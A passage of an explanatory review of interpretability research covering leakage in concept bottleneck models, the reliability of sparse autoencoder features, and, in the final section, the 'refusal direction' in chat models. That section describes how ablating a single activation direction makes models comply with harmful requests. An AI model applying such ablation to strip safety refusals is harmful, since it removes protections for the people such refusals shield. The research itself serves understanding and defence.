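| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty worked on the simple images but removed little of the leakage on CIFAR-10. It hardly affected concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds. It also removed information irrelevant to the label, such as the scene's orientation in Shapes3D. The ordinary CBM's units reduced uncertainty about orientation by 20.6%, while the Minimal CBM's units didn't reduce it at all.

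Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lower label accuracy as a failure. In Shapes3D the label is the object's shape, and the concepts, such as its color and size, reveal little about shape. Models that pass on only yes-or-no concept values reach about 30% accuracy, so a model that scores 100% must be using information beyond the concepts.

That argument also shows that their leakage measure is incomplete. With the weakest penalty, measured leakage in Shapes3D fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but label accuracy stayed at 100%. The units must still have carried the object's shape, which the measure missed because it covered only the colors of the floor and walls.

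### The case for keeping some leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept labels are expensive, and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need, so a model that has to recognize reptiles may have no concept for scales. Concept lists generated by language models don't solve the problem, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

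A concept list C is complete if the picture X gives almost no further information about the label Y once the concepts are known, meaning that I(Y; X | C) is close to 0. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't use the remaining information, however well its designers train it. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that interpretability doesn't justify a large loss of accuracy, and concludes that designers should control leakage instead of removing it.

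The leakage worth keeping is what the paper calls benign leakage. Suppose each concept's representation Ĉᵢ has two parts, C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals together contain everything about the label that the concepts lack.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all the other concepts. What C̄ᵢ adds about the label matches what the true concept adds.

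The "dark wings" unit with four outputs fails the sufficiency test because a correction overwrites the whole unit and leaves no residual. If the unit instead encodes only wing color and a separate, unnamed unit encodes migration, the residual contains the missing bit about migration. The wing unit, like the true wing color, then adds no information about migration. An ornithologist could correct the wing color without disturbing the prediction.

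Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, keep leaked information through a correction in a similar way. For each concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the picture, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

Suppose v⁺ = (1, h) and v⁻ = (0, h), where h is a clue about habitat. With p = 0.9, the mixture is (0.9, h). If an expert corrects the concept to "absent", p becomes 0 and the mixture becomes (0, h), which still contains the clue.

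To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the label loss under full intervention to the usual training loss:

L_int = Σ L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

The expression g(x | C := c) stands for the concept layer after someone has set every concept to its true value. With the best possible f, this loss equals the remaining uncertainty about the label:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change the first term, so reducing the loss means increasing the second, which is what sufficiency requires. But this proof assumes localization. The argument that training also produces localization depends on the hypothesis that networks favor simple solutions. If f already receives the true concept in a known place, reading it there is simpler than having g encode it again somewhere else.

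### A leaky model of birds

The main experiment used the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 attributes. The leaky model had a unit for each of those 22 attributes plus 500 unnamed units, and its training included the loss under full intervention. The comparison model had only the named units, and its second half learned from true concepts.

The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the other model. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The leaky model also improved when the researcher corrected its concepts.

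Espinosa Zarlenga compared how the models used the attributes by taking the five units with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared an average of 4.31 of these five. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one.

This overlap is good evidence that the two models rank the named attributes similarly, but weaker evidence about how much the leaky model relies on them, because a unit's influence depends on its range as well as its weight. A named unit that ranges from 0 to 1 with a weight of 2 can change a species' score by 2, while an unnamed unit that ranges from 0 to 100 with a weight of 0.1 can change it by 10. The 500 unnamed units could also have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight, and the accuracy gap of 26 percentage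 points suggests that they matter a great deal.

The extra loss had similar benefits on four other tasks, but only for models that had somewhere to store the leaked information. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 attributes, it made an ordinary joint CBM more accurate than the non-leaky model before any correction, but the joint CBM's accuracy fell as corrections overwrote its units. When the bird model had all 112 attributes, even leaky models trained without the loss improved under correction, though less than the non-leaky one.

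Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections less effective when new data differ from the training data, and that models may learn misleading shortcuts. The paper describes shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't rebut the safety concern.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. Designers specify which concepts may influence which classes, so that in a clothing dataset "T-shirt" depends directly only on "tops". A separate side-channel carries information that the concepts lack, and training discourages the model from relying on it too much. They define leakage as accuracy above the best achievable from the true concepts. By this definition, leakage in the migration example is 50 percentage points. But they exempt side-channels, so a low leakage figure for such a model doesn't measure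 how much of the prediction bypasses the concepts.

### What a successful correction shows

Espinosa Zarlenga treats response to correction as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts properly. One of the paper's experiments suggests that this test is too easy to pass. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in the next-to-last layer of an ordinary network and trained the network with the loss under full intervention but no penalty for wrong concepts. The network still became correctable. The chosen neurons also learned to predict their assigned attributes, with an average AUC of 80.8%, which Espinosa Zarlenga presents as a sign of localization.

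The AUC shows that the network partly encoded the attributes in those neurons. The response to correction is weaker evidence of this, because training repeatedly set those neurons to the true values and the rest of the network learned to use them. If the first half of the network always set a unit to 0.5, the second half could still learn what to do when someone entered 0 or 1. Corrections would then improve its predictions even though the network had never detected the concept.

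Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a nearly identical case. They built a benchmark of cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. They wrote the rule that assigns each robot's type from features such as a round head, pointed feet and knees, so they know which concepts matter and by how much.

An ordinary CBM using seven concepts from the rule classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, and 92.0% after the researchers corrected its concepts. A network without concepts scored 88%. But the CBM could detect knees no better than chance in the small pictures. When the researchers set the weight on knees to zero, the gain from correction shrank from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2, so most of the gain depended on a concept the CBM couldn't detect. Part of the original gain came from removing the random guesses about knees, since the model was more accurate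 before any correction when it ignored knees.

Conversely, some models respond well to correction while relying on leaked information. Parisini and colleagues describe one way this can happen in a CEM, which they call alignment leakage. Training with corrections may teach the model to put more information about the label into whichever vector matches the truth. For a dark-winged bird, the vector for "present" might contain detailed clues about the species, while the one for "absent" contains very few. Entering the correct wing color then selects the vector with the better clues, so accuracy rises even if wing color itself is irrelevant. The researchers found this pattern in two of five datasets, including the bird dataset.

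Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether a model relies on leaked information by rounding its own concept predictions to yes or no and entering them as if they were corrections. This gives the model no new facts, so any loss of accuracy must come from what the correction overwrites. On the robots selected for correction, a CEM with the seven concepts lost 16.4 percentage points of accuracy when it received its own answers and gained 18.0 when it received the true ones. The ordinary CBM lost nothing with its own answers and gained 25.4 points with the true ones. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as a probability of 0.55 for round ears, so the CEM's loss may overstate its leakage.

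The benchmark also tests whether leakage can make up for a missing concept. The researchers replaced the concept "pointed feet" with six specific foot shapes that appeared in training, then tested the models on ten shapes. For the 40% of test robots with unfamiliar feet, none of the listed concepts indicated whether the feet were pointed. Even with every listed concept corrected, the ordinary CBM classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

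The results partly support Espinosa Zarlenga's argument. Before any correction, the CEM was right 85.8% of the time and the ordinary CBM 77.6%, so passing on more information from the picture helped. But even with perfect corrections, none of the four kinds of concept model the researchers tested outperformed the network without concepts.

The CEM's vectors contained the missing information. A probe trained on some of the robots with unfamiliar feet was 99% accurate at classifying the others' feet as pointed or not. A probe trained on familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones across four runs, which suggests that the CEM encoded unfamiliar feet differently. The model's second half had learned only from familiar feet, and pointed feet affected its output much less when they were unfamiliar. The second half therefore made little use of information that a probe could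 recover, so the leakage fell short of what sufficiency is supposed to provide.

Leakage scores can be misleading here too. In one run, the CTL was 0.052 for the ordinary CBM and 0.098 for the CEM, but only 0.002 for an energy-based CBM. The energy-based model's concept outputs contain almost no extra information, but it predicts the label directly from the picture, without using those outputs, until someone corrects a concept.

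Skirzyński and colleagues also examined label-free CBMs, which replace human concept labels with scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a phrase matches a picture. They compared these with CBMs trained on human labels, using real photographs:

| Photographs | Concept labels | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
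| Skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species | Human annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird figures come from a single run, but the robot results show the same pattern. On the robots selected for correction, replacing a label-free CBM's concept scores with the true values lowered its accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, and replacing them with the model's own rounded answers lowered it by 11.3. Most of the drop therefore came from overwriting the scores, whether or not the new values were correct.

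## Letting the network propose the concepts, then comparing them with ours

Label-free bottleneck models don't need human labels, but their designers still start with a list of concept names. Researchers using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) start with a network's activations instead. They train the SAE, a small network, to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a large dictionary, and they name the features only afterward. An SAE trained on the bird classifier's activations might therefore reveal a habitat feature that nobody had thought to label. But the features also depend on how researchers built and trained the SAE, so they may not match the distinctions the classifier itself makes.

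### How the dictionary forms

Given an activation x, the SAE's encoder computes one number for each feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches a feature off. The decoder multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts both halves to make this sum small on average:

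‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values for each input.

The dictionary usually has far more features than the layer has numbers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 numbers. With so many features, countless combinations rebuild x equally well, and the sparsity term favors one with few active features. Researchers who use this method assume that the network uses that combination too.

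Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature most. There are too many features to do this by hand, so they often have a language model write a short description of each one. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, gave the model ten images that strongly activate the feature and ten that don't activate it. To score a description, researchers commonly test whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active in new examples. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that this score depends on the quality of the description and the test as well as on how interpretable the feature is.

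### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Suppose a network encodes color and shape separately, with three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six features could have one for each color and one for each shape. But Leask, Bussmann and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that an SAE with nine features can do better on its training objective by having one for each combination, such as "blue square".

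Let b and s be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square", so that a blue square produces the activation b + s. Two features, one for each direction, rebuild it with a value of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along (b + s)/√2 rebuilds it just as well with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it, even though the network represents color and shape in separate directions.

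Training a sparse autoencoder to activate few features can also produce feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". If the "lion" feature's direction already includes the "starts with L" part, the general feature can stay off when the word is "lion". Someone who examined only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letter of "lion".

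Larger SAEs also split features. Leask and colleagues describe an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger SAE. One was active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ordinary text.

If SAEs found the network's own units, their list of units should be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into others. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical, and they tested SAEs of different sizes on the small language model GPT-2. To check completeness, they moved features from an SAE with 1,536 features into one with 768. In the larger SAE, 657 features, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding features of this kind tended to improve reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information.

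Training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one tested whether those features were atomic. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

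These parts are clearly meaningful, but the second SAE captured only 55% of the variation in the directions. The breakdown also doesn't prove that GPT-2 handles Einstein in parts. A network could treat Einstein as one variable and still place its direction near those for "scientist" and "German", because similar words tend to follow all three. The result about completeness is better supported. The choice of dictionary size partly determines which concepts are found, as the choice of a list of labels does.

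### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Even at a fixed size, the dictionary depends on the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. In an SAE with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, 42% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

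Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

Small dictionaries can be much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature SAE five times, and on average 93.3% of the features matched across runs. By contrast, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged even when the similarity between runs is within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

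Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. That is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but they used a smaller dictionary and matched features only by decoder direction.

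Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features were active about 2.4 times as often, so removing four times as many unstable features more than offset the difference in frequency. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more often, and phrases less often, than descriptions of stable ones.

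As a group, the unstable features occupied similar regions of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The highest similarity between directions from different runs is 0.67, so no pair meets the 0.7 threshold for a match. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so the two SAEs locate the same information but divide it into different features.

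Stability is a sensible filter, but a feature can be stable because of correlations in the data. If nearly all dark-winged birds in the photographs stand in marshes, every run may find the same "dark wings in a marsh" feature, even in a network that computes dark wings and marshes separately.

### Good scores for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model describe and score 100 features from each. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the scores were similar to those for trained models, even though the randomized models had learned no concepts.

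A control condition suggests why. Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token (a word or piece of a word), so the same token never produced the same input twice. The scores fell to about the level of guessing. A random network, by contrast, still turns "cat" and "dog" into reliably different activations, so an SAE can find a feature for "cat" that a language model can easily describe.

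The scores did not capture one difference between the features of trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts. In random models, they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks.

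However, Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones, and in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that language already consists of sparse, meaningful units, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) need not be sparse in the record of a game.

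A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the pipeline that describes and scores the features. Their explanation fits the success of a different method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts directly in a network's activations, without an SAE. Across three language models, average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions and 0.60 to 0.68 for random ones. Of 175 concepts, none reached the threshold in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third.

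Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. They fixed the feature directions at random values in some SAEs, fixed the encoder at random values in others, and in the rest let the directions move only a limited distance from where they started. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

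The limited-movement SAE can still learn a good deal, so its directions are not purely random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value r, but it could still move toward a perpendicular target t. For example, 0.8r + 0.6t meets the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with t.

Their other experiment avoids this difficulty because the true features were known. They generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 artificial features, about 20 active at a time, with some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features behind them.

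### Comparing sets of examples

When an SAE feature gets the name "dark wings", the match between name and feature can be close or loose. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make this precise by treating both as sets. The human concept C is the set of activations that people would call dark-winged. The model's unit θ is the set of activations for which a chosen feature, or every feature in a chosen group, is active. They define three levels of agreement:

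- Detection: θ covers all of C, apart from a share with probability zero. It may cover much else too.
- Separation: θ covers C and excludes everything else in the observed data.
- Approximation: θ fits C tightly over the whole activation space, including regions where there are no data.

Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 photographs, 200 birds have dark wings, and only those 200 are in marshes. A feature that is active on 600 photographs, including the 200, detects dark wings. A marsh feature perfectly separates the dark-winged birds from the rest. Only approximation rules out the marsh feature, because it also covers the case of a pale-winged bird in a marsh, which the collection doesn't contain.

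In absorption, the "starts with L" feature is inactive on some occurrences of "lion", even though "lion" is a subset of "starts with L". The feature then fails even at detection, although it may be active on nearly every other word that starts with L.

Approximation is difficult for a standard SAE because each feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, however far away. Enclosing a limited area in a plane takes at least three such boundaries, and enclosing a limited region in a layer of 4,096 numbers takes at least 4,097. An SAE with only a few dozen features active at once can't do that. The comparison also covers only which inputs activate a unit, not how the network uses that unit afterward.

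### Comparing cones of directions

A second approach compares directions. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, observe that SAEs and CBMs both learn a set of directions and combine them with weights that are never negative. The points one can reach this way form a cone:

{α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … : every α ≥ 0}

If an SAE has the feature directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), a CBM's direction of (2, 1) for "dark wings" lies in the SAE's cone because it is the sum of the two features. The direction (0, 1) lies outside the cone because it can only be made by subtracting the first feature from the second.

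Rocchi and colleagues use CBM concepts as a partial check on an SAE's dictionary. They expect the SAE to find many things that aren't on a human list, so they don't expect the two to match. But the dictionary is more plausible if a few of its features can reconstruct the directions of concepts that ought to be there. In their experiments, SAEs recovered the human concepts best at an intermediate level of sparsity.

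Requiring only a few features is essential because combinations of features from a large dictionary may otherwise reproduce any concept, meaningful or not. Even three directions spaced evenly around a circle can be combined to reach every point in the plane. Rocchi and colleagues therefore use several measures together and argue that none is sufficient alone. The anchors can also be faulty. If the CBM's "dark wings" direction leaks information about habitat, an SAE gets credit for matching that information.

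### A hidden concept that reverses a relationship

A concept missing from the human list can change how the listed concepts relate to one another. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, March 2026) illustrates this with a traveler who knows two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, both measured parallel to the Earth's surface.

Suppose the Earth has a radius of 1. A traveler a third of the way from the North Pole to the South Pole is 1.05 from the North Pole and 2.09 from the South Pole. Walking to the equator changes both distances to 1.57, so one rises as the other falls. But if the traveler instead digs halfway to the Earth's center, the distances fall to 0.52 and 1.05. Someone without a concept of depth couldn't make sense of both distances falling.

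To find such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare two concept directions from a CBM with one feature direction from an SAE. Let Z be the similarity between the two concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be the similarity of each concept to the feature. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

The two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth opposes both, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. Because Z and S₁S₂ have different signs, depth is a frustrating concept. Its strength is the absolute value of S₁S₂, which is 0.48 if S₁ = −0.8 and S₂ = −0.6. A pair's score is the highest strength that any SAE feature gives it, or 0 if no feature frustrates it.

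Ordinary cosine similarity counts every part of the activation equally, whether or not it affects the prediction. Parisini and colleagues use a task-aligned similarity instead:

S = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd), where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

Here q is the concept's direction and d is the feature's direction. For each input, p is the probability that an ordinary classifier assigns to "yes", and g is the gradient of its logit. The average covers inputs near the decision boundary. If g is always (1, 0), only a direction's first coordinate matters to the task. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) then have an ordinary similarity of −0.92 but a task-aligned similarity of 1.

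They tested the measure on a simulated treasure hunt, where the task was to predict from a signal whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance. The CBM's only concepts were the distances to the two poles. Depth changes both distances on a round Earth but neither on a flat one. Over 50 simulations per geometry, the task-aligned score was significantly higher on the round Earth (p = 0.0054), while the ordinary (Euclidean) score showed no significant difference (p = 0.118).

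A p-value of 0.118 is inconclusive about whether ordinary similarity misses the effect. But the same pattern appeared in 600 further simulated datasets, where the researchers controlled the correlations directly. Frustration again made the CBMs less accurate, while ordinary classifiers did equally well whether the hidden concepts opposed or reinforced the relations among the known ones.

But the measure cannot detect frustration in a linear classifier, no matter how its concepts relate. The gradient of such a classifier is the same for every input, so the two sides of the sign condition always agree.

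Parisini and colleagues also tested real data. In news headlines, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both rise with emotional intensity. A CBM that detected sarcasm from positive and negative sentiment alone had a higher frustration score than one that also used intensity. The score also fell for photographs of gulls and terns when they added "solid wing pattern" to "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape". Both differences only just reached significance (p = 0.0488), and each comes from ten training runs with overlapping data. The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance. Nobody has yet shown that a high score can lead someone to a concept they didn't already have.

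### Chess concepts with and without names

McGrath and colleagues' probes found human concepts in the chess network AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues (2025) instead started from the network's own concepts. De Santis and colleagues report that Schut's team extracted concepts AlphaZero had learned and was able to teach them to grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues' result is evidence that the human list of concepts doesn't cover all of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, and that people can learn a concept that has no name. That grandmasters can learn a concept suggests it is coherent and useful in chess. To show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose its moves, one would also have to change the concept inside the network and see whether the moves change.

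### Bottlenecks built from discovered features

De Santis and colleagues use discovered features to build a CBM. Human lists can include concepts that the data can't teach, so they take the concepts from a trained image classifier:

1. Train an SAE on the classifier's activations and discard features that are almost never active.
2. Have a language model that can read images name each remaining feature.
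3. Have it mark whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images per concept.
4. Train a new concept layer on those marks, and then a simple linear classifier on the concept layer.

They compared the result with earlier CBMs that also get their concepts automatically. To keep explanations short, they adjusted every model so that about five concepts accounted for 95% of the total contribution to a class's score.

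| Photographs | Original classifier | CBM from its own features | Best earlier CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new CBM also predicted its own concepts better, with an average AUC of 90% on the birds, compared with 62% for the best earlier CBM. De Santis and colleagues train its concept layer on the language model's marks instead of using the SAE features themselves, because they regard a feature's name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does. The layer may therefore match the name better than it matches the original feature. Its accuracy is good evidence that the named concepts can be read from the classifier's activations, but weaker evidence that the classifier used them.

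To test how much of the accuracy depends on what the concepts mean, De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words and repeated the process. The real concepts did better with three to five concepts per prediction, but the random words did about as well with ten or more, because of leakage. An earlier method marks each concept only on images of its assigned classes, so a concept assigned to a single species is practically a label for that species. With that method, random words matched the original classifier using just one or two concepts per prediction.

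*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also builds a CBM from SAE features, but it uses a language model to filter the list of concepts. The language model is instructed to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help tell classes apart and are free of shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. This is reasonable for building a trustworthy new classifier, but it would remove "marsh", which may be the most important entry for someone who wants to know what the old classifier relied on.

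One way to test whether a set of discovered concepts explains the original network is to compute the network's output from them. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja found that earlier tests of this kind were unreliable. One test trains a small extra network to compute the output from the concepts. Given a perfect explanation, the extra network matched the original network's top answer only 9% of the time, but given random concepts it matched 97.6%. Another test gave a perfect score even with every concept's importance replaced by a random number, because it never uses the importances.

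Their own test allows only a weighted sum, since that is roughly what a reader of the explanation has to do mentally. For class i, it multiplies each concept's value by its stated importance and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σ αᵢₖ × (value of concept k)

It then compares these scores with the network's for every class. The average error was 0 with a perfect explanation and 2.70 with random importances. Even with random importances, the top answer matched the network's 97.5% of the time, so checking only that answer would have missed the problem. Kumar and Ahuja applied the test to current methods of unsupervised discovery and found that many whose concepts looked convincing in pictures were unfaithful.

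The test covers only the network's last layer, where the output is a weighted sum. A set of concepts can also pass the test while explaining very little. For example, the layer's own weights pass perfectly when treated as one concept per class, but the concept for "zebra" is then just the direction that raises the zebra score.

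## The refusal direction: one variable or several

Chat models are language models trained to follow instructions but to refuse some of them. For example, they usually refuse to help with a crime. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction in a model's activations controls this behavior. Later studies agree that the direction has a large effect, but disagree about whether it is the model's own variable for refusing, one of several such variables, or a stand-in for something else.

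### Removing one direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues computed the direction from two sets of requests:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The refusal direction is the same difference in means that Pahde and colleagues recommended for concept vectors. If the direction is necessary for refusing, ablating it should make a model accept harmful requests. If it is sufficient, steering along it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Both predictions held in 13 openly available chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

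A model might also stop refusing because ablation had broken it, so the researchers checked its other abilities. Scores on most standard tests hardly changed, but they fell on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later measured this drop in seven models. Removing the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points. They also searched for a direction that controls refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged, and removing that direction lowered scores by only 3.1 points. The original direction therefore seems to contain something that isn't needed for refusing.

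These tests show that models use the direction, but not what it represents. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so the difference in means that defines the direction could reflect the harm in a request, the decision to refuse it, or both. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of its effect, and acknowledge that it may represent "harm" or "danger".

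### Harmful requests and refused requests

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so to separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds and recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens between the instruction and the model's reply.

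Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so the accepted harmful requests lay among the accepted harmless ones.

In the chat model Llama 2, a harmfulness direction computed from the activations at the end of the instruction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. Yet adding either direction to the activations on a harmless request made the models tested refuse it, so testing only whether adding a direction causes refusal can't distinguish the two.

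Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have different effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their conference slides give these examples:

| Request | Normal answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
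| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer as a change in perceived harm should. The refusal direction did not make the cake seem harmful. In the bomb example it produced "No", an odd answer if it had made the request seem more dangerous. A simpler explanation is that the refusal direction favors negative or refusing words.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret than the one for harmfulness. Commenting on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that a model answering "No" is still answering the question, whereas a real refusal would be declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that the direction may simply elicit refusal words. They considered it an open question whether models have any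 further concept of declining.

Other results also support the claim that models register harm separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations that track harmfulness and tested it on harmful requests that Qwen2 had complied with. It identified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests. Harmfulness could therefore be detected from the activations in many cases where the model didn't refuse. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and proposes a training method that couples them.

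"Harmfulness" may itself cover several variables. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more with the type of risk than the refusal direction did. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that directions for different kinds of harm share some structure but don't converge on a single direction. It also warns that a direction can score well on familiar data by picking up superficial features of the wording.

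### Eleven reasons to say no

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. A user may ask a text-only model to play a song, leave out information the model needs, or ask what it had for breakfast. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including several kinds of safety refusal and mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

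Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and policy refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing information or abilities. But when Joad and colleagues added the directions to the activations of three chat models, most had nearly the same effect. The models refused both harmful and harmless requests more often.

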